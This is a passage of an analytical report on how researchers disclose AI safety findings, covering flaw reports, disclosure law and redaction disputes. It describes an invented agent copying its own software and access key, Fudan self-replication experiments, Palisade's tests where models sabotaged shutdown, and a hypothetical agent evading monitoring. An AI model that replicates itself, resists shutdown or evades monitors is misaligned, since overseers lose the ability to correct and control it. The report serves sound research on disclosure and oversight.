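- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
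- the policies that the flaw violates
- tags that help the recipient set priorities
- for flaws in a model's outputs, a statistical measure of how often the bad output appears

The last field is the main difference from software practice, and it addresses the problem of rare behaviour. A company told that the behaviour appeared in 3 of 50 runs knows roughly how many runs it needs to check the claim, which it can't work out from a single alarming transcript.

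Developers should publish a policy with a broad scope, rules of engagement for testers, and an exemption from liability for people who follow those rules. Longpre and Appel want companies to promise not to take legal action unless there is evidence that a researcher broke the rules. They also want companies to accept anonymous reports through an interface that lets the researcher and the company keep talking while the company reproduces the flaw. Many companies offer a plain email address, which does this badly.

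The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would pass each report to everyone who could help, including the developers of other affected models, suppliers of training data, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it. The centre would have to be very secure because its files would list unrepaired flaws in the world's most capable models.

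In the talk, Longpre said the next step was to build this system. By late 2026, several projects covered parts of it. HackerOne's AI safe harbor provides the liability exception for companies that choose to adopt it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of some flaws that aren't security holes. California has a reporting portal that anyone can use, and the largest American developers share findings with each other. None of these takes one report from an outsider and sends it to every affected developer.

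### An invented case

Suppose a researcher rents two machines and builds an agent on a commercial model. She asks it to clear a backlog of damaged files on the first machine. The agent also has permission to log in to the second machine, a spare. A firewall lets the machines reach only each other and the model developer's service. In three of 50 runs, the agent copies its own software, settings and access key to the spare machine and sets the copy to start automatically. She did not mention copying in her instructions.

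The weights never left the developer's servers, so this isn't self-exfiltration. The copy is a program that calls the model through her account, so she can disable it by cancelling the key. That makes the finding much less urgent than the same behaviour in an open-weight model, where the copy could include the model itself.

The observed rate is 3 in 50, or 6%. To show how uncertain it is, she uses the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that works well with few events:

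(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.06, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 16%. The simpler textbook formula would give −0.6% to 12.6%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Her flaw report might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model name and exact version; the agent's software, tools and settings |
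| Timestamps | Start and end of all 50 runs; time of each copy |
| Description | In three runs the agent copied its software, settings and access key to a second machine and set the copy to start by itself. No instruction mentioned copying. |
| How to reproduce | Full prompt, set-up scripts for both machines, transcripts of all 50 runs |
| Policies violated | None that clearly applies |
| Frequency | 3 of 50 (6%; 95% Wilson interval 2% to 16%) |
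| Tags | Agent; copied software only; no attacker; no outside system affected; may affect other models |

The policy field is awkward to fill in because usage policies mostly restrict what people may ask for, and she didn't ask for this. If the developer has published rules for how its models should behave, she should cite those.

She should also describe what the agent read and wrote just before it made the copy. If it wrote that the first machine kept crashing and the work needed a backup, the behaviour is careless but understandable. If it had just read a notice that the first machine was about to be switched off, the finding is more worrying. A model's stated reasons can mislead, so she should quote them as evidence and include the transcript.

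Sending all 50 transcripts, and not only the three that show copying, answers any suspicion of selective reporting.

### Who hears first, and when

On the day she sees the copies, she should cancel the key, save the logs, delete the copied software and check that the firewall blocked everything it should have. Then she should write to the developer within a day or two, without waiting to refine her estimate. She can run the test 500 times afterwards and send the better figure then. If the rate held at 6%, the interval would shrink to about 4% to 8%.

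A researcher should tell the developer first because it can do the most. It can search its own records for other agents doing the same thing, add a block and retrain the model. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) likewise suggests that the developer may be the main first responder to a loss-of-control risk, since it can contain or withdraw the model.

She should ask the company to repeat the test at least 150 times. If the true rate is 2%, near the bottom of her range, 50 attempts would miss the behaviour more than a third of the time.

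The researcher also needs to find out whether other developers' models do the same. If a model does it in 6% of runs, fifty runs have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. But some companies' terms forbid such a test without an invitation, so she may not be able to find out whom to warn. She can instead send the other companies her scripts and let them run the test themselves. It seems fair to give the first developer about two weeks before she sends them, and there is little reason to wait longer when the finding doesn't help an attacker.

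Forty-five days is a better waiting period before publication than 90. Longer waits give software companies time to write a patch and millions of people time to install it, but an AI developer can change a model on its own servers for everyone at once. The researcher might agree to an extension if the developer shows her a specific piece of work that needs more time.

Suppose the company replies in a month that it has retrained the model and seen no copying in 50 runs. By the same Wilson formula, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, which is above the rate she reported. To bring the upper limit below 1%, the company would need about 380 runs with no copying. She should ask how many runs the company did before she describes the flaw as fixed.

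### When to go to a government at once

This case does not justify an emergency call, because the copies stayed on her machines, nobody was at risk, and cancelling one key ended the incident.

If a copy has reached a stranger's computer, the researcher should immediately tell the computer's owner and the company hosting it, who can disconnect it, as well as the developer. If copies are still spreading and she can't stop them, she should also call the national cyber security agency or the police, without waiting for replies to her emails. The worst case would be a spreading open-weight agent, because no developer could turn it off. She may worry about admitting to a crime, and she should get a lawyer, but a delay would harm more people and make her conduct look worse.

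Two other situations justify going to a government early. The researcher may find signs that a company's model weights have left its control, and the agencies that deal with espionage and theft can help in ways the company can't. Or she may have good evidence that the developer is hiding a serious danger.

An ordinary argument about severity doesn't meet this standard. A researcher who goes to a government should compare the finding with what other available models do, to avoid another disruption like the one over the Fable 5 jailbreak. Officials can't judge how alarming a 6% rate is without knowing whether last year's model had the same rate.

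### Reporting capabilities as a matter of routine

O'Brien and colleagues wanted governments to hear about dangerous abilities regularly, not only in emergencies. They interviewed 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, and adapted coordinated disclosure to "dual-use capabilities", which include help with biological weapons, hacking, and evading human control through deception.

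The scheme has three roles. Finders, who may be company staff, contracted evaluators, government testers or independent researchers, discover a capability. A coordinator, preferably inside the US government, receives their reports and sorts them. Defenders, such as agencies, AI companies and firms that rent out computing power, then act on the reports. If a finder reported a hacking capability, the coordinator might alert the US cyber security agency, which could work with the developer to find and repair weak points in power and water systems before a rival built a similar model.

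Disclosing a dangerous capability differs from disclosing a flaw because there may be nothing in the model to repair. The private period before publication gives everyone else time to prepare. This suits research on self-replication well, because if an agent can now break into poorly protected servers and install itself, part of the solution is to protect those servers.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinating office would need about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. They expected most reports to come from five to ten leading companies. Independent researchers would send more low-credibility reports, though some would be important. Known experts could therefore get an electronic signature that moved their reports up the queue. This would save time, but it would put an unknown researcher with a serious finding at the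 back of the queue.

For sorting findings, they preferred a scheme that ends in a decision, such as "track", "attend" or "act", over a numerical severity score. They noted that without agreed definitions, one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more.

Autonomous behaviour was the hardest risk to fit into the scheme. Health agencies deal with biological risks and cyber agencies with hacking, but in 2024 no agency was clearly responsible for models that replicate themselves or deceive. The coordinator might have to track those risks until a more suitable agency was found. The scheme also built on reporting rules in a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The company reports the scheme relied on therefore lost their legal basis before Congress had created the office to receive them.

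O'Brien and colleagues also asked developers to give independent researchers a clear way to report a capability, assign staff to assess it, and publish response times. A company could do this in a few weeks without legislation.

### The companies' own exchange

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern, which explicitly include model autonomy. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations and safeguards.

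Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear exactly how companies used the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* has since reported that members shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention any actual exchange about autonomy. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers.

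In the invented case, this exchange could solve the researcher's problem of having many vendors to notify, since one message might reach five more companies in confidence. But she can't send that message herself, so she can only ask the developer to pass on her report, and perhaps to confirm in writing that it did.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told Congress in June that governments should strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. In that testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he cited the voluntary links that many developers already have with CAISI. He has a point about speed, but these channels connect companies with each other and with officials. Outside researchers have no place in them, so strengthening them would not help those researchers.

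Her options at the end of 2026 compare like this:

| Channel | Can she use it? | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | Can search its records, block and retrain | May play the finding down |
| Other developers | Yes, one by one | Can test their own models | More chances of a leak |
| Frontier Model Forum | Only through a member | Reaches six big companies in confidence | Leaves out SpaceXSI and Chinese developers |
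| CERT/CC | Yes | Finds contacts and sets a date | May decline, especially if no security flaw is involved |
| CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | She can write to them | Can repeat the test independently | Can't order a developer to change a model |
| State reporting offices | Yes in California, and in New York from 2027 | An official record | May not read it |

For most findings like hers, it is enough to tell the developer and then the other affected companies. If the developer disputes the result, it makes sense to tell a government institute next, which has the staff to rerun the test and no product to defend.

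### What the law requires, and of whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million.

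Outsiders have no such duty, but they may report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for confidential reports from the public. According to the text of the law at Counsel Stack, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review those from the public, so it could legally leave an outsider's report unread.

The invented case would not qualify anyway. Counsel Stack also carries the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts:

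- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

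The last part requires no injury, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is reasonable for developers, who would otherwise have to report every successful test of deception, but it also means the law mostly doesn't cover what outside testers find. Even a model that copied its own weights to a stranger's server might not count if nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that it resembles the Californian law but gives developers 72 hours to report. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must set up a reporting channel for developers and the public, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Here too, outsiders may report but don't have to.

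The European Union's AI Act also puts the duty on companies. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An independent researcher is not a provider, so the duty doesn't apply to her.

A proposed American federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would cover more. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that three of its four triggers, including loss of control of a model, require no harm. As in the Californian law, the trigger for deception excludes tests designed to produce deception.

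Making every odd test result reportable by law would be a mistake. The Forum argues that broad definitions bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that near misses belong in voluntary channels. Companies have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but other industries also handle near misses separately from serious incidents. American pilots, for example, report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses how those run by regulators differ from those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A voluntary channel for AI would need to accept reports from outsiders and have someone to read them.

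### What whistleblower laws add

Some of the most important findings come from people inside a company. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such disclosures. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

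The protection is strong, but it covers few people. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations. The new chapter doesn't protect uninvited researchers, and it probably doesn't protect embedded evaluators either, because they work for METR or Apollo Research rather than the developer. The ban on gagging contracts therefore doesn't seem to cover a developer's confidentiality agreement with an evaluator.

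The law also protects employees only when they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Outside evaluators aren't included, so a safety researcher at OpenAI who took a concern to METR could not rely on this chapter, even if the same concern would have been protected in a letter to the attorney general.

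European law is somewhat broader. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and their staff, and the AI Act extends that protection to reports of breaches of the Act. An embedded evaluator would have a better claim to protection in the EU than in California. A hobbyist who found the same breach through a public account would probably have no claim, since she has no working relationship with the company.

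## What should be published, and who decides?

After a researcher has told the developer and the waiting period ends, she has to decide how much to publish. In the invented case, an agent copied its own software to a spare machine in 3 of 50 runs. She could publish one sentence reporting that result, a folder with everything anyone would need to run the experiment, or something in between.

### Four things a report can release

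Her report can state that the behaviour occurred. It can give the rate and the conditions, including the model version, the exact instructions and the number of runs. It can include the transcripts, which record what the agent read, wrote and did. It can also include the scripts and scaffold in a form that other people can run to reproduce the behaviour.

| What she releases | People checking the claim | Defenders | Attackers |
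|---|---|---|---|
| That it occurred | Can't check anything | Know to look for it | Learn that it is possible |
| Rate and conditions | Can judge the evidence and spot a leading prompt | Can decide how urgent it is | Learn which model to try |
| Transcripts | Can see what the agent did, and what came just before | Can build monitors that recognise the pattern | May be able to copy the agent's commands |
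| Means of reproduction | Can rerun the test and vary it | Can test a fix | May get a working tool |

The danger of releasing transcripts and scripts depends on the kind of test. Her propensity test uses scripts that set up two machines and a dull maintenance job. These are of little use to an attacker who wants an agent to copy itself, because he can simply tell it to. In a capability test like the one by Air and colleagues, the agent breaks into a server before copying itself. The scaffold for such a test is much closer to a working attack tool, and a transcript of a successful run may show how to exploit the target.

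She has a different reason to withhold part of her scenario. If she publishes all of it, it may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the test and behave well. She could publish one version and keep a few variants private for retesting.

### The Fudan papers

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, could replicate themselves. The team connected a version of each model with about 70 billion parameters to a scaffold, told it to replicate itself, and left it alone. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten, and neither model ever refused.

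Ten trials are enough to show that a model can do something, but too few to estimate its success rate precisely. By the Wilson formula, Qwen's true success rate could be anywhere from 60% to 98%, and Llama's from 24% to 76%.

The test conditions also matter more than the title suggests. In the trials that the paper counts, the copy ran on the same machine as the original, and the agents did not have to break into anything. An earlier run between two networked computers had worked, but the team moved to a single isolated machine for safety. That was responsible, but the main results therefore don't meet the usual definition of self-replication, which requires a copy on another machine.

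Pan and colleagues also described an agent that avoided shutdown by replicating. They had added code that detected attempts to shut the system down and instructed the agent to copy itself first. They say openly that this shows what a bad actor could do, but a reader who saw only the abstract might think the agent had tried to save itself without being told to.

The paper identifies the shutdown signal as SIGKILL, which a Linux program can't intercept, so the description must be wrong somewhere. The mistake may not affect the result, but readers can spot it only because the paper explains how the scenario worked.

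In a larger second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the team tested 32 models ten times each. The agent now had to pass a login check with credentials the researchers supplied, then start its copy in a separate container (a kind of lightweight virtual machine) on the same server. Eleven models succeeded at least once. The best success rate was 70%, and a model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded 30% of the time.

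The paper gives the number of successful systems as 11 in its results and nine in its discussion. A list of all 320 trials would resolve the discrepancy. Even 11 is probably an undercount, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row.

The paper's most alarming claim is that an agent escaped "without explicit instructions". The researchers wrote a file announcing that the old system would be shut down permanently and replaced because it might replicate itself. They then asked the agent to analyse the file and to try to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. The agent copied itself to another machine. The result is interesting because the instruction didn't mention copying, but an agent told to keep a system running might reasonably think that making a copy would achieve that. The discussion section describes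 the same scenario as one in which the agent reads about the shutdown by accident while working on "an irrelevant task". Readers can see that this overstates the case because the paper also describes the instruction.

### What the Fudan team released

The first paper prints a complete log of one successful Qwen trial, with the file locations masked. The second describes the scaffold and test environment in detail and explains how a person would copy the system by hand. Such detail effectively gives readers what they need to reproduce the results.

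The team had a good reason for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own, generally stronger models on related tasks and found that they couldn't complete the main steps. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests underestimated the models, and that nobody can settle the question because the companies didn't publish enough detail about their scaffolds. Without that detail, an outsider can't tell whether the Fudan scaffold was better or the Fudan task was easier, and both seem possible.

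The papers probably gave attackers little help, because the scaffold was general-purpose and included no method for breaking into other people's machines. Publishing the same level of detail about a test that included break-ins would be much harder to defend.

Both papers call on developers to train models to refuse instructions to replicate, but neither paper's discussion mentions telling Meta or Alibaba before publication. The companies couldn't have recalled weights they had already released, but advance notice could have helped them with the next release, since the absence of any refusals to replicate points to a specific gap in a model's safety training.

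### Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, where Air and colleagues work, has also tested whether models resist being switched off. Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues there gave models a series of simple problems, which they fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would trigger a script that shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophy paper that examines the tests, explains that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

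Palisade posted the first results, for OpenAI's o3 model, on social media in May 2025. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs when it was instructed to allow itself to be shut down, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. The difference is far too large to be chance. Readers would have learned little from a bare statement that "o3 resists shutdown", because the rate depended so heavily on the instruction.

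Palisade published its prompts, code and transcripts, and other researchers soon used them. In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that made finishing impossible. When the two researchers told the models plainly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting it.

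Palisade then tried clearer wording itself. Its full study covered 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models still interfered with the shutdown when told not to, up to 97% of the time in some set-ups. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt.

This exchange shows the benefit of publishing openly. Within a few months, critics had proposed an innocent explanation and shown through testing that it accounted for some of the behaviour, and Palisade had shown that it didn't account for all of it. The release also posed little safety risk, because knowing how to make a model skip its own shutdown during a maths quiz doesn't help anyone attack a hospital. In a case like this, advance notice to the developer gives someone who knows the model a chance to point out an ambiguous instruction before the press reports the findings, though it doesn't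 protect anyone from an attack.

### What would count as good evidence?

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have criticised how researchers report such findings. "Lessons from a Chimp", a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers became attached to their animals and reported striking anecdotes, such as one about a chimpanzee that seemed to invent a phrase. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that it was often imitating its teachers' signs.

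Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research risks the same mistakes. They say researchers attribute human motives too readily, rely too much on anecdotes and description, and often lack a clear theory of what they are testing. They also criticise studies that have no control condition. A single transcript in which a model writes that it wants to survive is an anecdote, even if it is alarming.

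The Fudan upgrade scenario is weak by this standard because it has no comparison condition. The team could have run the same task with a file that didn't mention a shutdown, and with an instruction that didn't ask the agent to keep the system running. If the agent copied itself just as often when the file didn't mention a shutdown, self-preservation would be a poor explanation. Palisade did better because it varied its instructions systematically, though mostly after its first results had become news.

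This criticism could be taken too far, because an anecdote can justify a warning even if it can't support a claim about why an agent acted as it did or how often others would. The UK Institute's own test a year later, in which a Mythos 5 agent invented people to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, was also an uncontrolled observation, but nobody should have waited for a control group before telling GitHub.

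*Revisiting the shutdown problem* similarly separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that, without substantial intervention, some future systems will resist even when that would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results may support the first claim, but the second needs further argument. The paper adds that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. A researcher who publishes results only from the alarming models or set-ups hides this evidence.

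A report should give the result and the number of runs for every model and every condition the researcher tried. It should quote the instructions in full, because a paraphrase such as "an irrelevant task" can hide what caused the behaviour.

### Veto, redaction and attestation

Uninvited researchers mostly decide for themselves what to publish, though a bounty's terms may restrict them. Invited evaluators have usually given the company some control over what they publish. The company may be able to block publication (a veto) or remove particular information (a right of redaction). It may also require attestation, as OpenAI does with Apollo Research, which means the company must confirm any employee's remark that the evaluators can't verify independently.

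Three recent assessments show how these controls differ:

| Assessment | What the company could remove | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment | Anything, including the whole review | That Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended heavily on it |
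| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and when OpenAI refuses an attestation |

Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to the October review after Anthropic commented on it, but their conclusions stayed the same. They expected different terms in future. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced that month, the company reportedly has no veto and can require redactions only in certain categories.

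In November, however, METR described Anthropic's right as covering "any non-public information", which is very broad, because such information is the main thing an embedded evaluator goes inside to see. METR had begun work on the assessment in August, so it may have done part of that work under older terms. If the newer terms are narrower, the difference should be visible in the next assessment.

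Anthropic had a veto over the October review but removed nothing from it, then removed a great deal in November. The most likely reason is that the October review relied on a single internal report, while the November team saw raw data about how Anthropic trains its models. Deeper access shows an evaluator more that the company will want to keep confidential, so if she negotiates for better access, she also needs to negotiate harder over what she can publish.

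Mowshowitz quotes the terms Apollo Research announced for its pilot at OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training gave models reasons to subvert their developers, and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would notice subversion. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

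That last rule is sensible, but it will be hard to apply when evidence is both confidential and unfavourable. Suppose Apollo finds a transcript in which an agent evades OpenAI's monitoring. The transcript embarrasses OpenAI and also shows how to evade the monitor. OpenAI could ask in good faith for its removal on security grounds, and Apollo couldn't easily prove any other motive. It is also unclear who decides if Apollo refuses, because the wording is only that OpenAI "may request" redactions.

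Attestation, in which the company confirms or denies a statement, is a reasonable check on hearsay, since an engineer may misremember a number or an evaluator may misunderstand what she hears. But the company is also the subject of the report. The evaluator's right to announce a refusal helps because readers can draw their own conclusions from it, especially if she can say what the statement was about. Readers would learn far more from "OpenAI declined to confirm how often staff switch off the monitor" than from "OpenAI declined to confirm one of our findings."

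### METR's November assessment

The clearest test of redaction so far came on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The assessment did not directly concern self-replication or shutdown, but its subject matters for safety because if AI systems improve their successors quickly enough, people may not have time to notice and correct problems.

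Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week study by METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%.

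The main public evidence on the speed of AI progress is an index that combines many benchmark scores. By this measure, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. An outsider who has only the index could fairly conclude that the pace has nearly tripled or hardly changed.

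METR had other evidence for its estimate, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

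Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence has some merit. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, a public account of what speeds it up could increase that danger. But a company would also want to keep such an account from its competitors. Anthropic lists both kinds of secret when it explains why it uses outside evaluators: information useful to malicious actors, and commercially sensitive information about computing and training. Readers of the assessment can't tell how much of the missing evidence belongs to each kind.

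The redactions also affect some conclusions more than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders can at least argue about the benchmark index, but they have to take the absence of bottlenecks on trust, which is the more important claim because it concerns what happens next. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress ask to see the full version.

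Even with the redactions, the assessment gave the public information that was missing from the public version of Anthropic's own report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the one METR read privately. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic was less certain. It put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but also thought an overall speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

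Anthropic's public statement was defensible given the company's own estimate, but it sounded firmer than the private one. Outsiders could have learned this only from an evaluator who had read both. So an evaluator whose evidence is mostly secret can still usefully check whether a company's public statements match its private ones.

### Misuse and false alarms

A confidentiality agreement doesn't necessarily prevent an evaluator from publicly disagreeing with a company. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used non-public material and said that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. But readers who can't see the evidence have to decide whether to believe METR or the company.

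Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. Cotra works at METR, but the essay gives her personal views. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies because the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. A financial auditor checks accounts against settled rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims about it that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute.

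Palisade's shutdown tests support her view, since Google DeepMind's researchers could test the innocent explanation only because they could read the instructions. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the evidence on bottlenecks in the same way. Openness also makes an evaluator's independence matter less, because anyone can rerun the test. Evaluators' power is mostly public pressure, and openness strengthens it because companies find it harder to dismiss a warning published with its evidence.

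The main arguments for restraint are the risks of misuse and false alarm, which have different implications for what to withhold. The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold transcripts and working tools, but rarely a rate, a confidence interval or the wording of a harmless task.

A false alarm usually comes from publishing too little. The dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak got worse because officials lacked a comparison with weaker models. Detail also disappears as a story spreads. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives METR's estimate as "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, without the range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is normal for a news summary, so researchers should put the uncertainty in their first sentence, where it has some chance of being repeated.

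### Different versions for different readers

Canada has published the most practical guidance on this question, as part of a series by government AI institutes. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), takes transparency as the default. At a minimum, evaluators should report the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest.

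The guidance recommends confidence intervals in almost every report. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87 may therefore be no better.

Evaluators should withhold dangerous test material, such as questions about making weapons, and attack methods that would help a malicious user. They should also withhold part of a test so that developers can't train on all of it. They can instead describe how they built and checked the withheld material, or supply invented examples.

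The guidance distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. The researcher in the invented case could divide her material like this:

| Material | Public | Government institute | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied its software in 3 of 50 runs (2% to 16%) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full instructions and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All 50 transcripts | Yes, without the access key | Yes | Yes |
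| Scripts for the published scenario | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpublished variants for retesting | No | Yes | No |

She can publish a lot because her agent didn't break into anything. If it had, the public should get a description of the break-in, but the transcripts and scripts should go only to the other two and to the owner of the vulnerable software, who would also need them.

In her case, the developer doesn't get the unpublished variants, although the guidance says developers may need detailed findings. It already has what it needs to reproduce the behaviour. If it also had the variants, it could train the model to pass them, and a government institute could no longer use them to check whether the fix works in situations the developer hadn't seen.

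People inside the arrangement for METR's November assessment saw the evidence, while everyone else saw a table of what was missing. A government institute could have read the full version and stated whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions, without publishing any of it. That would be weaker than open replication, but better than asking the public to trust one evaluator.

The guidance also assumes that the evaluator decides what to withhold. In an embedded assessment, the company decides much of it, and for reasons the guidance doesn't list. The guidance's examples concern misuse and the integrity of tests, not commercial secrets. A company may have a legitimate claim to protect such secrets, but evaluators should label those redactions separately so that readers don't mistake a trade secret for a public danger.

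### Does a deadline make sense when there is no fix?

A 90-day disclosure deadline in software assumes that the vendor can write a patch. If there is no known fix for an agent's tendency to copy itself, there is no reason to expect one by day 90. A developer could argue that publishing then would help only attackers.

The fact that the behaviour occurred, how often it occurred and under what conditions should be published on a fixed date, whether or not a fix exists. People who use the agent can protect themselves without a patch, for example by limiting which machines it can reach, but only if they know about the behaviour. Without a fixed date, the developer also has a reason to keep saying for years that its work is nearly finished.

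The argument is much stronger for a working tool. If an open-weight model can break into servers and install itself, releasing the scaffold after 90 days would give attackers a usable weapon while the servers were still exposed. No fixed delay makes that safe, so the researcher should hold the tool back until circumstances change, such as when the owners of the vulnerable software repair it or ordinary public tools can do the same thing.

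A condition for withholding material could become an excuse for permanent secrecy, so someone should review it regularly, and every 90 days would be often enough. A government institute or a disclosure coordinator could check what other tools can now do and decide whether withholding the material still protects anyone. Neither the researcher nor the developer should do the review, because the researcher may want publicity and the developer may want to keep the findings quiet.

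Redactions could expire in the same way. Data on how Anthropic trained its models in October 2026 may be valuable to a competitor today but will lose much of that value as methods change. An agreement could require the company to release redacted evidence after a year unless it gave a specific reason to keep a passage secret. Outside researchers could then check whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions, including its finding on bottlenecks, and later evaluators would know how far to trust a similar judgement.

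## Who should set the rules, and should they be law?

Anthropic can require METR to cut confidential passages from a report, OpenAI can forbid outsiders to test its models for safety, and either company can change these rules when it likes. People disagree about whether companies should keep this power. Some trust companies to keep improving their own commitments, some would let a profession of qualified evaluators set the standards, and others want the rules written into law.

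### Voluntary commitments

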